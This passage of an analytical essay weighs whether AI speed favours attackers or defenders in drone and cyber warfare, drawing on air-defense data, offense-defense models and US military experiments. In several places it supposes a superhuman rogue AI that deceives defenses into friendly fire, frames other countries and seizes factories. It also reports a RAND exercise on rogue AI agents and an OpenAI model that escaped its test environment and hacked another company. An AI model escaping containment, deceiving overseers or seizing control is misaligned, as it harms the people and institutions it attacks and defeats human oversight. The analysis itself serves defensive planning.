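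The 97.3% in the earlier example has a hidden cost, because it counts a drone as detected when any one sensor reports it. Suppose each sensor also mistakes 5% of birds for drones, again independently. The defenders could demand that two or three sensors agree:

| Sensors that must report it | Drones detected | Birds mistaken for drones |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 78.4% | 0.7% |
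| All three | 34.3% | 0.01% |

If 1,000 birds fly past a base in a day, the first rule produces 143 false alarms and the second only seven, but the second misses more than a fifth of the drones. The second rule also makes hiding easier, because the attacker has to fool only two sensors instead of all three. Good fusion software does better than these simple rules because it combines degrees of confidence, but it still needs a threshold for raising an alarm.

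How much evidence defenders should require before responding to a possible drone depends on the response. Turning a camera toward a suspicious noise takes almost no effort, so one weak report can be enough, while firing a gun over a city should require much more evidence. AI helps mainly by speeding up the extra checks. In a saturation attack, though, there may be too many suspicious objects to check with the available cameras.

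Ukrainian air defenses can't tell Russia's decoys from armed drones, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000. Interceptors are cost-effective against Shaheds, but at the success rate Ukraine's interceptors had in February 2026, destroying a Gerbera would cost several times its price.

Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. Suppose an attack uses them in the same proportion, with 60 armed drones and 50 decoys, and an AI classifier recognizes 80% of the decoys but mistakes 5% of the armed drones for decoys. The defenders can then ignore 40 decoys, but they also ignore three armed drones. This trade is worth making only if they would otherwise run out of interceptors. The attacker could make the trade worse for them by putting warheads in a few of the decoys.

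### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one plane as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile.

The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas and probably hit every one. But the two incidents with friendly planes made up 18% of their engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

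Several failures combined. The encrypted radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. According to Energy Daily, a Royal Air Force inquiry found that the battery that hit the Tornado hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. The inquiry also blamed generic rules for recognizing radar-homing missiles, which didn't account for how unlikely Iraq was to fire one from the air. Batteries received little information from other radars that might have corrected the mistake. The system also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust it.

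The board noted that such automation would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles. A system that mistook one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile would have produced about 41 false targets, more than four times the number of real ones. The board recommended more operator control, better identification and more data sharing.

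The American military has since replaced the old identification system with a newer encrypted one, and IBCS is meant to provide the shared picture that the Patriot crews lacked. Yet on March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The cause was still under investigation when CENTCOM announced the incident, so it may have been human error, software error or both.

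Drones make it harder to tell friend from enemy, because cheap ones rarely carry the equipment that identifies a fighter jet as friendly, and because defenders fly so many of their own. Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, while Ukraine flew even more interceptor sorties. Defenders can track their own drones by having them report their positions, but the enemy can jam or imitate the radio signals that carry those reports.

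A superhuman attacker might cause friendly fire on purpose. If it tricked automatic guns into shooting down a few of the defenders' own aircraft, commanders might switch the guns back to manual control, and the real attack would then face much slower human crews.

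## Whether attack or defense gains more from AI speed

Commanders who switch their guns back to manual control lose the speed that AI gave them. That should hurt defenders more than an attacker, who can spend months on a plan that defenders may have seconds to answer. But an attacker can also use its speed without anyone's approval. Researchers disagree about whether attack or defense gains more from speed, and some of the best work suggests that the answer changes as both sides improve.

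### Why people disagree

Armed forces automated last-second defense first. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, points out in *Swords and Shields* that autonomous weapons have mostly served tactical defense so far. His examples include mines, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships, and systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. A missile skimming the waves at 300 meters per second comes over a warship's horizon less than 30 kilometers away, so the crew has about a minute and a half to stop it. The attacker may have spent weeks choosing the target and would gain little from saving a minute.

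Kallenborn also thinks defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper, because they don't have to move and their designers know the ground the weapons will protect. But he doesn't conclude that defense wins. Armies can automate almost any weapon, including swarms that overwhelm air defenses, and leaders who risk fewer soldiers may be more willing to start wars.

The firmest claim for defense concerns hacking. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders gain more from AI automation because attacking a network takes creative deception, which is hard to automate. That may be true of today's AI, but a superhuman attacker would presumably be very good at deception.

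Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, lean toward the view that AI favors attack. They argue that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects similar arguments that hackers choose whom to hit, when, and for what purpose, need only one success, and face less bureaucracy than defenders.

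Most of these advantages are older than AI. An attacker doesn't need to think fast to choose an undefended place and a foggy night. Speed helps the attacker more once the fighting has started. An AI that needs no approval could notice that a defending gun has jammed and send drones through the gap in the defenses before the defenders' officers have agreed on what to do.

Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense, even within hacking, and Corsi and colleagues say that one AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. The answer probably does vary, but knowing that isn't very useful without knowing what it depends on. One important factor is how much both sides spend.

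### Spending more on both sides

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between offense and defense can change even when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. Theories often treat the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, it should need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. But a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an invader can walk around the shorter one. The paper suggests that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was a significant reason why France hadn't extended its fortifications along the Belgian border.

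In their model of an invasion, the defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. The attacker packs as many soldiers as it usefully can into a few points. In the version they use for their graphs, there are ten points and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If each point has room for 100 soldiers, the model gives these results:

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
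|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

Growth in both armies helps the attacker at first, because it can concentrate its extra soldiers while the defenders have to spread theirs out. Further growth helps the defenders, because the attacker can't fit any more soldiers into the point it is attacking, while the defensive line there keeps getting thicker.

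Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If each side finds one, the attacker knows of 0.9 flaws, on average, that the defender doesn't. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

AI matters here because it makes it cheap to run more copies of a program or operate more robots, which has much the same effect as extra spending by both sides. Whether that eventually favors defense depends on four conditions, which together are enough to produce the pattern:

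1. A fully defended point lets almost nothing through.
2. With enough money, the defenders can fully defend every point.
3. With less money, they leave gaps that the attacker can use.
4. The attack fails if every point holds, and does real damage if even one doesn't.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula in which the expected number of hits on a target is

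*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the target. If *P* is 70% and *Q* is 100%, then 100 missiles against 100 interceptors score 30 hits, and 1,000 against 1,000 score 300. Growth on both sides only helps the attacker. The defenders would need a virtual wall of interceptors to escape this, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they could build one without the interceptors getting in each other's way.

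Defending drones could coordinate their movements, hover in one area, and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to benefit attackers first, and call it "plausible but far from certain" that they will eventually benefit defenders. They also warn that their result matters less if most of the fighting is with guns.

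Ukraine's current interceptors are closer to the missile case, because an interceptor that blows itself up against one Shahed can't stop another. A reusable interceptor that shoots or nets its targets would fit the more hopeful argument better.

Some scholars doubt that today's drones favor attackers. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* argues that drones are vulnerable to attack and require costly equipment and trained operators. A superhuman AI wouldn't need trained operators, but its drones would still be vulnerable.

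### Twenty weak points

A simpler example shows how much a small difference in ability can matter. A defended place has 20 weak points. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender closes each one with probability *d*, independently of what the attacker finds. A given weak point lets the attacker in with probability *a*(1 − *d*), so the chance that at least one of them does is

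1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^20

| Attacker finds | Defender closes | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 88% |

Two equally good AIs can therefore produce almost any result. If both are poor, the attacker rarely finds a weakness. Excellent AIs also favor the defender, because although the attacker finds nearly every weakness, the defender has already fixed most of them. The defender does very badly when both AIs are moderately good, and an attacker that can choose its moment would strike then instead of waiting for the defense to catch up.

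The last row is the most worrying for defenders with a weaker AI. Closing 90% of the weak points still leaves two open on average, and this attacker almost never misses one. To get the chance of a breach down to 1%, the defender would have to close about 99.95% of the weak points.

The formula assumes that the two sides search for flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that two sides using automated tools might find more flaws in common than two sides using human experts, which would help the defender. If both sides always found the same flaws, there would be no breach. But a superhuman attacker would presumably also find flaws that the defenders' AI can't recognize, which is the worst case for the defender.

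An excellent AI may also not be enough for defense in every field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker one. Once both sides approach the limit of what is possible, a better AI no longer helps much, and the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defense in that field.

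### Software flaws and gaps in an air defense

A software company can write one patch and copy it to a million computers, and the patch works as well against a thousand attackers as against one. A gun protects only the area around it and can run out of ammunition. Enough drones can saturate any gun, so in air defense *d* falls as the attacker sends more drones, and the attacker can lower it further by destroying guns.

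Air defense has some advantages over cyber defense. A hacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can keep trying, but a drone attacker loses every drone that the defenders shoot down. Air defenders can also see many of their gaps on a map, while a software flaw may go unnoticed for years, and programmers keep adding new ones.

The more hopeful outcomes in the table seem harder to achieve with guns than with software. Defenders could conceivably close 99% of the flaws in a program that rarely changes, but Kyiv's AI turrets left most of the city uncovered.

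### What the research on hacking adds

Researchers have analyzed AI's effect on attack and defense most thoroughly for hacking. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how better AI would change each of nine common arguments that hacking favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict.

Lohn identifies 44 likely effects of AI. They cover changes to software and networks (11), hardening systems before an attack (10), tactics during the fight (8), attackers' incentives and opportunities (4), and strategy and crises (11). Many point in opposite directions. AI could write more secure or less secure code, and it could produce fixes faster but also find flaws that are hard to fix. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain, and counting the effects on each side wouldn't show which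 side gains more, because one effect could outweigh all the rest.

His most useful point for physical war is that speeding up a step helps only if that step was causing the delay. Companies already write software fixes fairly quickly but take much longer to install them, because an update can interrupt a service or break something else. The automated gun in the earlier example likewise gained almost nothing from a faster start.

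Lohn also argues that defenders can often use better AI during the fight. They can run large models on their own computers, while an intruder has to hide a small program on the victim's machine or risk discovery by communicating with a server elsewhere. Drones have a similar problem. A small quadcopter can't carry the computers needed to run a large model, and if it relies on a radio link to one, the defenders can try to jam the link. This gives an air defense an advantage, though planning the attack well in advance reduces how much each drone has to compute on its own.

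Other parts of his analysis don't carry over to drones. An organization that can't protect an online service can choose not to offer it, as most governments have done with internet voting, but a government can't shut down a city to keep it from being attacked. AI systems can also practice hacking against each other entirely on computers, so both sides can learn faster than they could by flying real drones.

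Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if they invest, and many organizations don't, as Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. They argue that underinvesting used to be a fairly sensible gamble, because there weren't enough skilled hackers to attack everyone. AI removes that protection. A town without air defenses is making a similar gamble, and it could lose if drones and the AI to fly them become cheap enough.

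The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, much like Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. A month before the paper appeared, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into another company, which is an early example of those short-term opportunities.

### When both sides keep learning

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, so it can't show how each side reacts to the other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models hackers and defenders who both become more capable over time. In the model, the attackers' advantage in causing system-wide losses compounds, and only protections in place before the attack reduce the worst irreversible losses. The model is about finance, but the point about irreversible losses applies at least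 as strongly to a war in which people die.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) is more encouraging about speed. In its model, the defender can spend money on finding flaws or on responding faster after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all the extra money into faster response. The minimum cost of deterring the attacker falls by about 24%, from 3.40 units to 2.58, when the defender can invest in response.

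That result depends on whether a response can limit the damage. Removing a hacker after an hour instead of a week protects a lot of data, but shooting down a drone after it has dropped its bomb doesn't save anyone from that bomb. Fast response is worth more against a long campaign, where defenders who quickly trace the drones to a factory can prevent the next raid.

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, unlike in either model, the two sides learned by trial and error, as teams of simulated players competed in many millions of games. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers found a way to ride on top of the boxes, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes in place beforehand.

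In the hide-and-seek games, no new strategy gave either side a lasting advantage until the last one, which the hiders, the defending side, found. But the hiders had time to prepare in every game while the seekers couldn't move, and losing a game did them no harm. Defenders in a war might not get time to prepare or a chance to try again after losing.

### Who has to approve a shot

American policy is more relaxed about automated drone defense than about most other autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that protect an occupied base, ship or vehicle from urgent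 or saturation attacks, as long as they target objects instead of people.

An automatic gun guarding a base from drones fits this description well, but an interceptor that hunts drones over a whole city might not. Commanders must also follow the law of war and their own rules of engagement. Those rules can be stricter than the directive, and Brigadier General Ross's complaint about approvals suggests that they often are.

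How people approve shots can matter as much as whether they have to approve them. The automated gun in the earlier example stopped eight drones without human approval. It stops only three if a person takes three seconds to approve each shot, which loses most of what the automation gained. It stops seven if the person approves the whole engagement once, but then the person has no chance to catch a mistake about a later target.

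The June 2026 memorandum that ordered an update of the directive aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. His concern is reasonable, given the planes that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Yet more testing also delays weapons that could save troops from drones, so too much of it could make them less safe.

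Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. This confusion could needlessly slow drone defense if officials apply rules meant for weapons that target people to weapons that shoot down drones.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

Officers coordinating more than a single gun have to decide which aircraft, missiles and sensors to use against which targets. The U.S. Air Force has tested AI for this work since 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

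In the second experiment, DASH 2, the task was to write detailed plans for striking a set of targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The AI was about 400 times faster per plan, but The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that some of its plans were bad or nonsensical.

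The results of DASH 3, held in September 2025, look much better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the AI tools produced plans in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

This compares the best machine with typical people, which favors the machine. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, also quotes a lieutenant who called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so the staff added problems such as closed airfields by hand. The officers kept the final decision. An imperfect tool can still be useful when people get more than half of their own plans wrong.

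In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH combined several AI tools to identify objects, match them with weapons and produce plans. An Air Force captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, and the analysis was still under way.

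If it is roughly right, making one step 400 times faster made the whole job only five or six times faster. The tasks differ between the experiments, so the comparison is loose, but the result is what you would expect when people still have to read and check the plans. If an hour-long job includes ten minutes of human work and AI does the rest instantly, the job gets six times faster, and no improvement in the AI can speed it up further.

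A superhuman attacker wouldn't spend those ten minutes on checking. But it doesn't need to plan quickly before its first strike, while a defender who gets a good plan 40 minutes sooner can move aircraft before the drones arrive. So the experiments offer some evidence that defenders benefit more from fast planning, at least at the start. Once the attacker has to react to the defenders' moves, it benefits from speed too. The Air Force hasn't published results against an opponent that used AI to change its plans during the battle. A further DASH experiment reported in September 2026 put a Space Force member in charge of the crew, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no new figures for speed or accuracy.

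### A government that doesn't know who attacked

National leaders may be slower than any gun crew or planning staff. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about an attack by rogue AI agents. The research organization RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 people in total, including seven current or former senior government officials. The participants played members of a committee that advises the president.

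In the first half, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread worldwide and started taking over factories.

The participants' biggest problem was finding out who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to shut down networks before the AI spread, and they couldn't do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspicious data centers and preparing to disable dangerous robots and drones. But the participants thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down such machines, didn't know which ones to shut down first, and had no plan ready.

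Many players in the two-hour game thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so widely. But the game's designers decided how far the AI had spread and that a week would pass before anyone identified it, so the exercise is weak evidence of how long identification would really take. It is much better evidence that officials would disagree about what to do until they had identified the AI.

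Faster AI might help defenders identify an attacker by comparing evidence from thousands of computers. It could also make identification harder, since AI may be good at imitating other hackers' style, as Lohn expects. An attacker that frames China could gain days while the Americans prepare to fight the wrong enemy, no matter how quickly their guns can aim. An AI could also frame China with drones by building them from Chinese parts and launching them from a ship near Taiwan.

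### Starting a war by mistake

Defenders who take people out of decisions to save time lose a way of catching mistakes. In 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A machine programmed to respond within seconds might have treated the warning as real.

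Rare mistakes add up when a system makes many decisions. If an automated defense handles ten alarms a day and wrongly treats one in a thousand as an attack, it makes such a mistake every 100 days. If a person checks each alarm and catches 19 out of 20 mistakes, one gets through about every five and a half years. This check is very valuable in peacetime, when there are few alarms, but nearly impossible during a swarm attack, when there are hundreds at once. Automating more as the danger rises would therefore make sense, but a mistake is also most likely to start a war during a crisis.

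In their introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller describe two ways existing AI could affect that decision. It can advise leaders, or it can act by itself in automated self-defense. The second is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone in government deciding on war. An automatic gun near a border might shoot down a neighbor's patrol aircraft, and the neighbor's defenses might respond by attacking the gun. If both sides have automated their responses, they could exchange several rounds of fire before any official responds.

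Lohn warns that mistakes become more likely when people delegate decisions to AI for its speed rather than its reliability. He adds that attackers may be able to trick defensive programs into doing the damage for them. A superhuman attacker could send a few drones in each direction across the border between two countries, provoking each country's defenses into attacking the other.

Defenders could reduce this danger by letting machines shoot down whatever threatens their own territory, while people decide on any strike against another country. The guns would still respond almost as quickly. A mistake could still kill the crew of a friendly plane, but it would be less likely to set off an automatic exchange of fire. However, strikes on the attacker's factories abroad would still have to wait until a government decided whose factories they were.

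## Whether defenders could design and field countermeasures in time

Quick decisions don't help much against a drone that existing weapons can't hit. The defenders have to invent a new countermeasure, make it and get it to the troops while the attacker is already using the drone. AI can speed up the inventing a lot, but it speeds up manufacturing and delivery much less, and those delays hold back a superhuman attacker too.

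### From wreckage to a new weapon

An AI design loop for defense would go roughly like this:

1. Troops recover a crashed drone. The AI goes through its electronics, radio signals and flight data and works out what has changed since the last version.
2. It proposes countermeasures, anything from a new jamming signal to a new interceptor.
3. It simulates thousands of engagements and drops the proposals that fail.
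4. Engineers build the best few and try them against copies of the captured drone.
5. Factories receive the drawings, order parts and start production.
6. Troops get the new equipment, and weapons already in service get new software. Data from the next attack goes back to the AI, and the loop starts again.

Russian manufacturers have begun bolting jammers onto attack drones to defeat cheap interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Defenders using this loop could examine a captured jammer to learn which frequencies it covers. The quick fix is to move the interceptors to another frequency, which works until Russia jams that one too. A more durable fix is an interceptor that can finish the attack without a radio link. The P1-SUN Long, which the Ukrainian company SkyFall presented in June 2026, seems to come close. Its AI can find a target up to 800 meters away,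 and once an operator confirms the target, the drone locks on and attacks automatically. The AI learned from more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026), so combat footage is already being used to improve the software for later fights.

The attacker also adapts, and it can learn even from failed attacks. In November 2023 a Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, turned up in Ukraine with a 4G modem taped to its tail fin. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Ukrainian analysts thought the drone was reporting its position over Ukraine's own phone network. If the reports stopped before the drone reached its target, the Russians could guess that there was an air defense at that spot and send later drones around it. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the device.

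### What AI has sped up so far

Some published time savings are huge, but they usually cover only one step. In 2024 an American team used automated design software that could shape a drone's body in under ten minutes, given its weight, power, dimensions and payload. The team designed, printed and flew the drone within a day, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force researchers design, build, fly autonomous aircraft in 24 hours*.

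A more ambitious example is the Venom, a strike drone that two American companies took from concept to first flight in 71 days. One of them, Divergent Technologies, used AI-enabled software to optimize the structure, then 3D-printed large aluminum sections, which avoided the usual tooling. Army Recognition's *U.S. tests Venom autonomous strike aircraft after 71-day development cycle* (2026) notes that the companies haven't disclosed the drone's range, payload or cost. It's also unclear how much of the speed came from AI rather than from 3D printing or reusing proven electronics. Divergent itself says its approach makes new programs two to five times faster, a large gain but much smaller than the ten-minute drone body might suggest.

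AI also helps with the paperwork that delays testing. Before a flight test, Air Force engineers have to write test plans, hazard analyses and many other documents. In *From weeks to minutes*, Cloys describes an AI tool that drafted one set of test measures in less than two hours, with under five minutes of initial human input, where people had needed more than 20 hours. Engineers still review everything, and nobody has shown that the tool makes the whole test program ten times faster.

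Real vehicles still take months to develop. Sandia National Laboratories, whose director credits AI with helping its staff "move faster," spent from October 2025 to March 2026 designing, building and testing a vehicle called Aires Tide. Government scientists then dropped it from 9,750 meters in two flight tests in May, and the data will inform later designs, Aerospace Testing International reports. Seven months is probably quick for a national laboratory, but an attacker could do a lot of damage in that time.

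### Cutting 180 days to 99

Suppose a new interceptor takes 60 days to design, 30 to test, 60 to build in useful numbers and 30 to get to the troops, or 180 days in total. If AI makes design and testing ten times faster, they take nine days instead of 90, and the total falls to 99. Even if design and testing were instant, building and delivery would still take 90 days.

A software update, such as better image recognition for turrets already in place, needs no new hardware and might take a day to send out. The same tenfold speedup then cuts the total from 91 days to 10.

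The attacker has to go through these steps too. Suppose its AI designs and tests a hundred times faster than people do, or ten times faster than the defenders' AI:

| Who and what | Design | Testing | Building | Fielding | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, new hardware | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| Defenders' AI, new hardware | 6 | 3 | 60 | 30 | 99 |
| Attacker's AI, new hardware | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 91 |
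| People, new software | 60 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 91 |
| Defenders' AI, new software | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Attacker's AI, new software | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker's better AI saves it about eight days on both hardware and software changes. That hardly matters for hardware, because a new drone takes three months either way, but with software it could let the attacker change its drones' behavior five times before the defenders had responded to the first change.

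The attacker also has a head start, because it can design and stockpile a new drone in secret, while the defenders usually can't begin a countermeasure until they have seen the drone or guessed that it's coming. If they first see it in a mass attack, they have to survive 99 days without a proper countermeasure. If the attacker has a second new drone ready 91 days after that attack, the countermeasure to the first drone arrives eight days after the second drone. It might still work against the second drone, but the defenders can't count on that.

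Defenders would be much better off if they could respond with software while the attacker had to change its hardware. They would then lack a countermeasure for ten days out of every 91.

The assumption about testing is probably the weakest, because flight tests need a range, a crew and decent weather, while a simulation can run overnight. If 20 of the 30 days of testing are flights that can't be sped up, AI cuts testing to 21 days instead of three, and the total for new hardware is 117 days.

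The time needed to build and field countermeasures isn't fixed either, and some of the delay is bureaucratic. U.S. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones within about eight days of the start of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Army Times (2026). He contrasted this with a process that used to take several agencies years. Janes reports that the system was working in the Middle East, with extra radars added, within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes. It took 142 days to become an official long-term program, according to Newdick (2026) in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*.

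That purchase was fast without AI, but Merops already existed, and the Army knew it worked because Ukraine had used it. Eight days is a realistic time for buying a countermeasure that someone has already designed and tested, which is a good argument for having many such countermeasures ready in advance.

A software update can show the attacker what the defenders have just fixed. Firefox's security fixes appear in its public code before users receive the updated browser. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases in October 2026, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker that obtained an air defense update could similarly turn it into an attack on guns that had not yet installed it, so the single day the table allows for fielding may be the most dangerous one.

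### New antennas and new airframes

The Geran drone shows how different the two kinds of change are in a real war. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that the drone uses to navigate. Russia responded with antennas made of several elements, which can cancel interference from several directions at once. Such an antenna can cope with one fewer jammer than it has elements. CSIS found that the Geran went from four elements in 2023 to a ring of eight by January 2025 and to 16 by March. A different 16-element design appeared about three months later.

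These steps fit an estimate by Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organization CNA, that new drones and new defenses appear in Ukraine on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to the think tank CEPA. Jamming remained useful even after both sides had improved a lot. In early 2026, a Ukrainian air force official said that it still neutralized nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

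Putting a jet engine on the drone took far longer. An Iranian-made jet version flew over Ukraine as early as January 2024, but Ukrainian intelligence didn't report that Russia was setting up its own production line until about a year later. The Russian version could reach about 480 kilometers per hour, twice the speed of the propeller model, but it used the old airframe, which wasn't strong enough for the forces involved. Russia introduced new airframes, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, in 2026, and by August it had reportedly stopped making the earlier jet model and was converting its production lines.

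The change is easy to describe, but it took about two and a half years. A superhuman designer would presumably have found the weak airframe in a simulation and saved many months. It would still have needed engines, new production lines and time to make the drones.

Ukraine has been slow to respond for the same reason. *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that at least two companies were testing such interceptors in June 2026. One had shot down a Geran, but not a jet-powered one. Ukraine improved its results against jet drones that autumn mostly with fighters, guns and interceptors it already had.

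### The dispute over six months

In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expects defenders with a six-month capability lag to lose, but Davidson thinks they would be fine because attack and defense would both take years to build.

Davidson and Kokotajlo imagine different owners of the factories. Kokotajlo imagines that by 2028 the leading AI companies have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors, and that almost all new technology comes from misaligned AIs in two companies, one American and one Chinese. Such an attacker would not need to spend years building an army, because it would already be running the industry that makes one, with its owners' approval. Only the defenders would then face the multi-year delay. Davidson's argument is strongest if both sides still have most of their building to do.

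Secrecy may matter even more than a lag in AI. Suppose an attack force and a full defense each take 24 months to build. Defenders whose AI is six months behind, but who start as soon as it is good enough, will have built three quarters of their defense when the attack comes. Defenders whose AI matches the attacker's but who suspect nothing until month 18 will have built only a quarter.

A visible buildup might not alert anyone. In AI 2027, the robot factories are in plain sight, but each government thinks the robots are its own. Davidson's argument requires people who see the factories to also recognize the threat.

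Kokotajlo also worries that defenders will have little time to prepare. In his scenario, for example, nobody can build tools to protect officials from a superhuman persuader until 2028, and by then the leading AI may already be undermining whoever tries. But he agrees that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop defensive technology, so part of this dispute is about how fast AI will improve.

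Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, holds a view closer to Davidson's. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to materialize, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. But he is writing about the rivalry between the United States and China, and he assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, an assumption Kokotajlo would dispute.

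"Years" is also too long an estimate for simple weapons, whichever side is building them. Ukraine's output of small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera rose from 3,000 to 5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. Output therefore doubled roughly every four months for three years, while the country was under bombardment. At that pace, a side that started six months late would have about a third as many drones as the other. Davidson's reply is therefore more convincing for bunkers, radars and large factories than for cheap drones, and it is stronger still if the defenders start with more industry than the attacker.

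### How large the lag is in 2026

No hostile superintelligence exists, so nobody can measure how far behind it defenders' AI would be. But comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones gives some idea of how far apart good AIs are at any one time. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's overall index, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

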